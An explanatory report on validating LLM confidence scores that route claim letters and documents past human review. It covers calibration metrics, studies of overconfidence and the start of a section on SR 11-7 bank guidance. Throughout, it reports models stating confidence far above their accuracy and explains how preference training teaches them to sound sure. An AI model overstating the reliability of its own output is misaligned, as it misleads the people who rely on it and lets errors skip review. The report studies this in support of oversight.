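# Validating and governing AI-generated confidence scores in production systems

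## What is an AI confidence score, and what do organizations let it decide?

An AI confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that accompanies an AI model's output and is meant to show how likely that output is to be correct. Many products that read documents or classify messages with a large language model (LLM, a system that generates text one small unit, or token, at a time) now supply a score with each result. An organization then sets a threshold and sends cases that score below it to a person or a stronger model, a step engineers call escalation. The remaining cases form the automated stream, whose outputs go into use without human review.

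### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Research papers call this self-reported score verbalized confidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses a typical method, which is to show the model a candidate answer, ask for a score from 0 to 100, and divide by 100. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish one-step reports, where the model gives the answer and score together, from two-step reports, where it gives the score in response to a follow-up question.

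AWS's *Assessment Feature*, the documentation for a document-reading tool from Amazon's cloud division, includes a complete prompt for two-step scoring. One call to a model extracts fields such as an account number. A second call gives a model the document and the extracted values and has it score each value from 0.0 to 1.0. The prompt defines 1.0 as "clear and unambiguous evidence", 0.8 to 0.9 as strong evidence with minor uncertainty, and 0.4 to 0.5 as weak or unclear evidence. It does not require that values scored 0.9 be correct nine times in ten. The administrator chooses the model for the second call separately, so a "self-reported" score may come from a different model than the one that extracted the value.

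A different route goes through token probabilities. Before an LLM writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software with access to those probabilities can use them directly. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the researchers ask the model whether its own answer is correct, True or False, and take the probability of "True" as the score:

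$$c = P(\text{True} \mid q, \hat{a})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\hat{a}$ the proposed answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a hybrid. The model begins to write a confidence figure, "0.", and the software averages over the ten digits that could follow, weighting each by its probability $P(d)$:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

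Suppose a model is writing a confidence score and gives probability 0.7 to 9 as the first decimal digit and 0.3 to 6. The score it writes will most likely begin with 0.9. If 9 counts as 0.95 and 6 as 0.65, the averaged score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86. The written score would then most likely meet a threshold of 0.90, while the averaged score would not, even though both come from the same model at the same moment.

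Agreement among repeated answers needs no access to probabilities. The software puts the same question to the model $m$ times, with some randomness in the generation, and scores an answer $a$ by the share of samples that match it:

$$c(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a^{(k)} = a]$$

A confidence score can be the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that agree. If 18 of 20 agree, the score is 0.90. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) offers the intuition that a confident model should give consistent answers, and notes that researchers turned to agreement partly because commercial interfaces may not expose token probabilities. However, a model can give the same wrong answer all 20 times. The method also requires an order of magnitude more computation, according to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026).

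Engineers can also train a probe or a separate checker to produce the score. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers a neural network computes before it outputs the next token) and predicts whether the answer is right. It requires access to the model's weights and a set of answers already checked for correctness. A separate checker runs outside the model. In FrugalGPT, a system that Moslem and Kelleher describe, a small language model takes the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it, and returns a reliability score.

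Self-reported scores are popular mostly because they are cheap and don't require access to a model's internals. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods and finds that 16 need those internals, so a company using another company's closed model can't use them. The other 11 need only generated text, but those that rely on agreement between outputs need several calls. A self-report needs only text access and one call (or one additional call, in Amazon's design), and anyone who can edit a prompt can add it.

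These signals all end up as numbers on the same scale, so it is easy to treat them as the same thing. Li, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Confidence as Control*, a survey of how systems use confidence, that agreement rates, stated figures and checkers' scores "are not interchangeable", even where each can trigger the same action. Some commercial scores are blends, such as the score for a field in Microsoft's document service, which "combines several inputs" according to the company's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026). A clerk who finds 0.93 in an output file cannot tell from the number what kind of evidence produced it.

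Lenders have sorted applicants by credit score for decades. Analysts fit those scores to records of whether past borrowers repaid their loans. An AI model's self-reported confidence is different because the model generates it as text, and it may not have been fitted to any outcomes.

Developers can do that fitting. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) cites an early case from 2022, in which Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to state confidence figures that matched its measured accuracy. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) ran a model on questions with known answers, then trained it to add a "confident" token after right answers and an "unconfident" token after wrong ones. Their score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. This score is based on recorded outcomes, at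 least for questions like those in the training set. A figure obtained by prompting has that basis only if the model's developer built it in.

### Three uses

**Choosing a model.** *Cortex AISQL* (2025) describes a database engine from Snowflake that lets users write queries in which an LLM answers a yes-or-no question about every row of a table. Calling a large model millions of times is slow and expensive, so the engine first runs a small one (Llama 3.1 8B) and reads the probability it assigns to "yes". The engine records a no if that probability is below a lower threshold and a yes if it is at or above an upper threshold. Rows in between go to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The engine learns both thresholds from a sample of rows labeled by the larger model, so it treats an answer as correct if it matches what the larger model would have answered.

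On six public datasets, the arrangement cut the mean query time from 976 to 336 seconds. F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true yeses the system finds, fell from 0.812 to 0.777. The small model alone scored 0.659. When the budget for large-model calls runs out, any remaining uncertain rows keep the small model's answer.

**Escalating to a person.** In AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, a document enters a review queue if any extracted field scores below the threshold. A reviewer then claims the document and corrects the values. Amazon recommends starting with a threshold of 0.8. An administrator can skip all pending reviews on a document with one click. Jacobson and Fulek describe in *How Ricoh built a scalable intelligent document processing solution on AWS* how the office-equipment maker used this Amazon accelerator as the foundation of its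 own document service.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) suggests writing the confidence thresholds into the prompt, such as a minimum of 0.90 for financial data. The threshold is then part of the model's input when it generates its score.

The industry term for acting without human review is straight-through processing. Microsoft attaches a score from 0 to 1 to each field its service extracts and presents high scores as the way to achieve this, naming invoices and claims management among the uses. In a companion announcement, Microsoft (2026) says the scores help applications decide when to proceed automatically, when to send results to human review and when to apply additional validation. In its guide, Microsoft tells customers to set a threshold for each field and to recalibrate the thresholds whenever they switch models.

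Box, a file-storage company, offers default confidence bands for its extraction product. Extracted values that score 0.90 or more "typically need minimal review", those from 0.70 to 0.89 need light review, and Box recommends manual review for anything lower. It also advises customers to validate these thresholds against their own documents.

The stakes of these decisions vary widely. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin for programmers, scores each possible problem in a code change from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those at 80 or above, so an error results in an irrelevant comment or a missed warning. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a higher-stakes use, in which an LLM labels each proposed code change as high or low risk and most changes now go live on the low-risk label alone. This gate resembles a confidence threshold, but the label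 rates how much damage a change could do rather than how likely the model is to be right.

The same threshold often determines both which cases are escalated to a person and which the system acts on without review. A company may describe its system by the review queue, because that is where its staff work, and overlook the cases that nobody reviews.

### Ten thousand claim letters

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 claim letters a month. A model sorts each letter and outputs a confidence score, and the company automatically processes every letter that scores at least 0.90. In a typical month, 7,000 letters meet this threshold, with a mean score of 0.96. The other 3,000 go to staff.

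If the stated confidence is right, 4% of the automated letters go to the wrong place, which is 280 a month. If the true accuracy in that group is 0.92, the number is 560, twice what the company planned for. Near the top of the scale, even a gap of four percentage points between confidence and accuracy can double the errors.

### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

For case $i$ of $n$, let $c_i$ be the confidence score, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

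Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the cases into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score, compares the accuracy in each bin with its mean confidence, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

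$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Papers often multiply the average gap by 100 when they report it. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports 17.62 for one agreement-based score, which is an average gap of nearly 18 percentage points.

If the automated letters form a single bin, the gap is |0.92 − 0.96| = 0.04, and the bin holds 70% of the cases, so it adds 0.028 to the total. If the scores on the other 3,000 letters are perfectly calibrated, the ECE for the whole system is 0.028. The automated letters, the only group that nobody checks, have double the expected errors even though this ECE looks good. Binning can also hide miscalibration within a bin, because overconfidence on some letters cancels underconfidence on others.

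The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared distance between the score and what happened, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination is a separate property: how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

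$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what coin flips would achieve.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 80% of letters and reports 0.80 on every one, its calibration error is zero, but the letters it gets wrong have the same score as the letters it gets right. A second model with the same overall accuracy might report 0.95 on half the letters and 0.65 on the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. It would also have zero calibration error, but a reader could use its scores to identify the letters more likely to be wrong.

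| Scores reported | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Letters automated at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on every letter | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.95 on half, 0.65 on half | 0 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 5,000, with 250 errors |

Lowering the threshold to 0.80 does not rescue the constant score. It automates all 10,000 letters, 2,000 of them wrong.

Near-constant scores occur in practice, usually at the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when researchers only asked for a percentage, whether the answers were right or wrong. The models' hidden states contained usable information about their errors that the stated scores did not reflect. Probes of those states separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where the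 stated scores ranked answers barely better than chance.

Scores can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. AUROC depends only on order, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. Microsoft reports that its new scoring method improved AUROC by about 9% with one model and 14% with another. That is evidence of better ranking, but it doesn't show whether fields marked 0.90 are right nine times in ten, which a customer with a fixed threshold also needs to know.

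Coverage is the share of all cases that falls in the automated stream. For a threshold $t$, coverage and the error rate within the stream are:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t] \qquad \text{error}(t) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]\,(1 - y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}$$

For the claim letters, coverage is 0.70 and the error rate is 0.08. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers the error rate if the score ranks letters reasonably well.

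Coverage is the only one of these quantities that the company can compute from the scores alone. The company knows from its logs that 7,000 letters passed and that their mean stated confidence was 0.96. Every other formula contains $y_i$, which indicates whether the output was correct, and nobody has recorded that for the automated letters. The company can't estimate the 0.92 until someone checks a sample of them.

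## Do the confidence figures that models report match how often they are right?

Models' reported confidence usually doesn't match their accuracy. In studies published in 2026, it was mostly too high, by a margin that depended heavily on the model, the difficulty of the task and the wording of the request. Most studies of larger models found that right answers tended to get higher scores than wrong ones, even where the scores were far from the models' actual accuracy.

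### Gaps between stated confidence and accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. These averages don't show that the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect.

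To isolate the effect, the researchers built a test whose difficulty they could control. They told a model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to give the probability that its guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth, which can be calculated from US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models reported 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Reported confidence rose as the task got easier, but by too little. The simplest explanation, according to Michael and colleagues, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and noisy signals respond too little to changes in difficulty.

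This matters to anyone who sets a single threshold for both easy and hard cases. Suppose 5,000 of the hypothetical company's 7,000 automated letters are simple, and the model sorts 98% of them correctly. Those letters account for 100 of the 560 errors. The other 460 errors fall among the 2,000 harder letters, where accuracy is 77%, even if the model reports a confidence of about 0.96 for both groups.

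Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better than the others on the life-expectancy test. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Those six also gave a multiple of 0.05 in 91.4% of their reports, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. If a model only reports multiples of 0.05, thresholds of 0.86 and 0.90 select the same letters.

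Later commercial models vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word lookups (such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel) and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103.

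Someone who guessed at random among the four options and reported 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, although they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. This score penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.90, while one given with 25% confidence scores only 0.06. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were either near 25% or above 80%.

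Within a generation, larger models generally scored better, but newer models did not always outscore older ones. Flash-Lite, for example, was one of the newest Google models in the test. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The researchers picked question types that tend to expose overconfidence, and their prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess, which may have encouraged models to use that figure. A company can't use these results to predict how the same models would do on its own letters.

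*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test closer to document processing. Sánchez gave the flagship models of six companies a folder of invented finance and insurance documents and 41 questions, most of which required combining facts from several documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with irrelevant ones mixed in. It had to give a confidence figure from 0 to 100 with each answer.

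He singles out two models as the extremes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the folder held only relevant documents. In the mixed folder, its high-confidence answers were about five points too confident. His counts can also be used to calculate the effect of a 0.90 threshold.

| Model and folder | Answers at 0.90 or above | Mean confidence of these | Accuracy of these | Errors let through | Errors caught |
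|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant only | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% | 22 | 4 |
| Fable 5, relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 5 | 8 |
| Fable 5, mixed | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% | 9 | 14 |

The threshold barely sorts GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at all. It would catch about 60% of Fable 5's errors, at the price of sending 21% to 31% of its answers to review. (The last row leaves out four wrong answers for which Fable 5 gave no figure.)

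Sánchez's results call for caution because he is the sole author, works at a company called Toryx, and argues for checkable evidence trails in place of confidence figures. His automatic grader also failed some correct answers because their wording differed from the answer key, for instance "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Such mistakes make a model look more overconfident than it is. Two of the 41 questions were defective, and a more tolerant matcher changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right. Those 46 are about 3% of all the answers, which is small next to GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 16 points unless most of the corrections fell on that model. The grading errors matter more for his finding that, across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the mixed folder had a confidence figure of 80 or more. A provisional regrading cut that share to about 50%.

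GPT-5.6 Sol also reported an average confidence of about 98 on a separate, easier quiz about reading charts, where it was right 97% of the time. On the harder task, the same average was 16 points too high.

The widest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model assigned a probability to each and then tried to settle them. An audit removed 13. For the remaining 87, the mean forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes. The model settled nine with computer-checked proofs, a success rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 0.5 every time.

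The forecasts still ranked the problems somewhat usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. Four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75 were solved (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.9. The design also favors overconfidence, because the model chose the problems it rated as promising, and picking the highest estimates from a large pool selects many that are too high. The forecasts were also made before any work started, whereas a routing system uses scores on finished answers.

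GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are the newest models in these studies, and both already have successors.

### Why models overstate their confidence

A common explanation starts with how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluating models this way makes them guess when unsure, as students do in a hard exam. They want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding new tests for made-up answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, that give no credit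 for expressing uncertainty.

This explains why an LLM answers when it should decline. It doesn't fully explain why the LLM then reports 95% confidence, because a benchmark that ignores confidence gives the same score to a guess labeled 30% as to one labeled 95%. Training on human preferences is part of the explanation. Developers ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the LLM to produce answers that the second model rates highly. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the LLM learns to sound sure.

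Papers from 2022 and 2023 found that models were fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text and became less so when developers turned them into assistants, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that such assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, which gave practitioners a reason to ask assistants how confident they were. Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models developers use to predict human preferences often favored high-confidence responses, whether or not those responses were correct.

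Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models before and after this assistant training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They also raised calibration error, measured from token probabilities, by nearly 16 points. In Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, it went from 0.04 to 0.24. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, even the untrained versions did badly, with errors of 0.17 to 0.52, and all six models got worse with training. (They asked about all four options for each question, including the wrong ones, so these errors aren't comparable with those from other studies.)

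They also found that a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. Average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the researchers attributed an answer to the model than when they attributed the same answer to the user. Attributing the model's answer to the user reduced overconfidence without retraining. Amazon's document tool puts extracted values in the prompt for a second call, so it may get some of this benefit by accident, although the experiment used exam questions, not document fields.

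Developers can also train against overconfidence directly, by building calibration into the reward. One such reward, for an answer with stated confidence $c$ and correctness $z$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains why the results can disappoint. Before this training, three models gave figures below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their figures were concentrated at the top of the scale even when the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model actually produces. In the paper's analysis, the training signal for each possible figure $c_i$ is

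$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states confidence figure $i$, $\eta_i$ is the adjustable quantity inside the model that sets this probability, $u_i$ is the figure's average calibration reward, and $J$ is the average reward over all figures. If a model would report 0.40 once in a thousand attempts, the signal in favor of 0.40 is multiplied by 0.001, no matter how accurate 0.40 would be.

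When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted between a few high confidence figures until their average matched its accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. To fix this, the researchers added a preparatory round of training on examples whose confidence figures cover the whole scale. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

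*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies components inside a small Qwen model that are involved in inflating its stated confidence. Six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same when the researchers reworded the request in three ways, so a badly worded request is not the only cause of the inflation.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, takes the more radical view that stated confidence is just more generated text, not a measurement. On this view, a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. Taken literally, this fits badly with the 0.94 correlation that Michael and colleagues found for reasoning models. But the paper's practical point, that calibration has to come from outside by fitting scores to checked answers, is hard to dispute for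 a model whose developer hasn't done that fitting.

### How the wording changes the score

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence again in two equivalent ways. One version paraphrased the request. The other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from one. For DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the rewording moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

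At those rates, 400 to 900 of the company's 10,000 letters would change streams because of a prompt edit, although the real number would depend on how many scores lie near the threshold. Some of Sonnet 5's change may be chance, because the researchers couldn't control the randomness of its output. DeepSeek Flash had the largest change, even though they ran it at the setting that removes most randomness.

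Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, varied the format in which models reported confidence as well as the wording. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on factual questions and mathematics. The models expressed confidence in three ways: a figure from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. When choosing whether to answer, a model earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and earned nothing for a pass.

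If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in much the same order. The researchers set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlation was 0.13 between the figure and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice, and −0.07 between the figure and the choice.

The models' decisions to pass were often inconsistent with the confidence they reported. Under the scoring rule, an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ on average, so passing only makes sense when $p$ is below two-thirds. The models reported confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on 26.8% of those.

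Larger models seem steadier. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score for stated confidence of 0.913 when the request for confidence varies and 0.986 when the request for the answer varies. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble, especially with prompts that offered a choice of verbal expressions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies AI judges whose confident verdicts are accepted and whose uncertain ones are escalated. Rewording the grading instructions changed 2 of 48 decisions by GPT-5.2, and repeating the same request changed 2 of 96. The samples are small and measure verdicts rather than confidence scores, but they suggest that a strong model can be fairly stable. The 4% change from rewording is still at the low end of the range Meyer and colleagues found for threshold crossings.

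Token probabilities have the same weakness. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed on four datasets and computed the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. When the prompt was just the question, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of the stated figures. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, their AUROC rose to 0.757, above the stated figures. The prompt also changed which signal had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, by margins too large to attribute to noise. Neither signal was well calibrated, and the stated figures had an average calibration error of 0.433. Earlier papers disagree about which signal is better, and details like the choice of prompt may explain some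 of that disagreement.

The answer key can also distort the result. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct answers that the key didn't include, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". When a correct answer is marked wrong, a high confidence score makes the model look overconfident. A company that checks its own letters against old staff decisions will have the same problem wherever those decisions were mistaken.

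### When low calibration error hides a weak score

Ghosh and colleagues also show how a good calibration result can mislead. They fitted several confidence signals to checked answers and compared them on 842 test questions. For the comparison they used a result from weather forecasting, published by Allan Murphy in 1973, which splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

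Reliability is a form of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each score level departs from the overall accuracy, and it is high when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy. The models were right on 28% of these questions, so uncertainty is about 0.20 for every signal.

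| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among 10 answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. Its fitted values stayed close to the average accuracy, much like the constant score of 0.80 described earlier. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the fitted score never exceeded 0.50, so a threshold of 0.90 would not have automated any cases.

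### Is agreement among answers a better signal?

On these numbers, agreement is the best single signal, and Ghosh and colleagues advise against routing on stated confidence alone. Meyer and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence was the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

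| | Ghosh and colleagues | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Questions compared | Facts and mathematics, 28% right | Trivia, 91% and 92% right |
| Sampled answers | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong answers | About 605 of 842 | 9 and 8 of 99 |
| Brier score, stated confidence | 0.171 | 0.042 and 0.049 |
| Brier score, agreement | 0.147 | 0.057 and 0.148 |

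Model size probably matters most. The small Qwen models reported 90 or more nearly all the time, and almost any signal that varies will beat one that barely does. The number of samples also matters, because three extra answers allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), which produces many ties. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. If the extra answers also agreed with every right answer, those four errors would tie with all the right answers and count half, giving an AUROC of (4 × 0.5 + 5) / 9 = 0.78, close to the 0.765 the researchers measured. More samples would break some of these ties but wouldn't help with a mistake that the model makes every time.

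Statistical power is also a concern. AUROC averages over the wrong answers, so with nine of them, a single one can move it by up to 0.11. Meyer and colleagues call their intervals descriptive for this reason. Ghosh and colleagues analyze far more wrong answers, but these come from one family of small models, and their matched comparison covers only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and task.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, helps explain the conflict. It tested three open reasoning models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. When both signals used the same number of samples, stated confidence averaged over the samples beat agreement among the answers in mathematics, science and the humanities. But agreement among eight answers beat a single stated figure by 0.794 to 0.713 in mathematics,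 0.755 to 0.738 in science, and 0.713 to 0.685 in the humanities. Which signal does better therefore depends partly on whether stated confidence is averaged over as many samples as agreement uses or taken from just one.

Agreement was also weaker when a model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. This may be because long reasoning already rules out alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples. On law questions, by contrast, a single stated figure was barely informative (0.574), and agreement was better at every sample size.

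The best results in that study came from using both signals. An equal-weight average of stated confidence and agreement, from two samples, reached 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in science and 0.749 in the humanities, better than either signal alone with eight samples. Meyer and colleagues tried a similar average, which raised the AUROC for DeepSeek and lowered it for Sonnet, but neither change was statistically clear. For a strong model, stated confidence is probably the best signal to use with a single call, and a second call is worth testing. For a small model that reports 95% on everything, agreement is the more promising signal.

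The tone of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looked at whether models hedge without being asked. The models left 75.3% of their wrong answers unhedged, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a question lacked context needed to answer it, only 5.7% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. A model handling a claim letter could easily fail to mention that the letter doesn't make clear which of two policies it concerns.

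### Should a score gate decisions or only trigger checks?

Meyer and colleagues conclude that confidence should trigger external verification, and Sánchez argues that a high figure cannot replace evidence that a person can check. The best argument for this position is that a low score is informative but a high score rules out much less. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked with the mixed folder, four of the five answers it scored below 90 were wrong, but so were 22 of the other 118. Sampling the same model again often reproduces the high-confidence errors that pass a threshold. Looking up a policy number in a database can also fail, but not because the model repeats a mistake.

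If low scores trigger a check and nothing examines the remaining cases, the score is still acting as a gate. This advice differs from an ordinary threshold only if high-scoring cases must also pass a test that doesn't rely on the score.

The case for gating is that biased scores can still be useful. Suppose a model reports 0.98 on a company's documents and is right 82% of the time, month after month. The company can fit the scores to its own checked cases and read 0.98 as 0.82. Recalibration can't make a model score its right answers above its wrong ones, but several models already did so. Meyer and colleagues' own data show AUROCs around 0.95, and the forecasts on open conjectures kept some ranking value despite a calibration error of 0.513. Sensitivity to wording matters less to a company that asks in the same words every time. Leaving the work to staff also produces errors, such as misfiled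 letters.

I think this argument stops applying when right and wrong answers share the same score, because recalibration changes the score for the whole group and cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

If GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers from the relevant-only folder all had the same confidence score, the corrected score would be 0.83 for each, and a company that requires 0.95 would automate none of them. The correction also holds only while the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same, because the hard-easy effect changes how often answers scored 0.98 are right when the mix changes.

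For the claim letters, the effect of raising the threshold depends on how the 560 errors are distributed between 0.90 and 1. If most of them have scores near 0.91, a slightly higher threshold removes them with little loss of coverage. If errors are as common at 0.99 as at 0.91, raising the threshold reduces the number of letters automated without lowering their error rate.

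## What does supervisory guidance on model risk ask for, and does it reach these scores?

US supervisors' current guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a confidence score that a language model reports about its own output. Even for the models it covers, a bank can depart from it without criticism from examiners. The guidance is still worth close study for anyone setting a threshold, because banks and their supervisors have spent years working out what evidence they need before using a number to make decisions, and most of their answers carry over to these scores.

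### What banks had to do from 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

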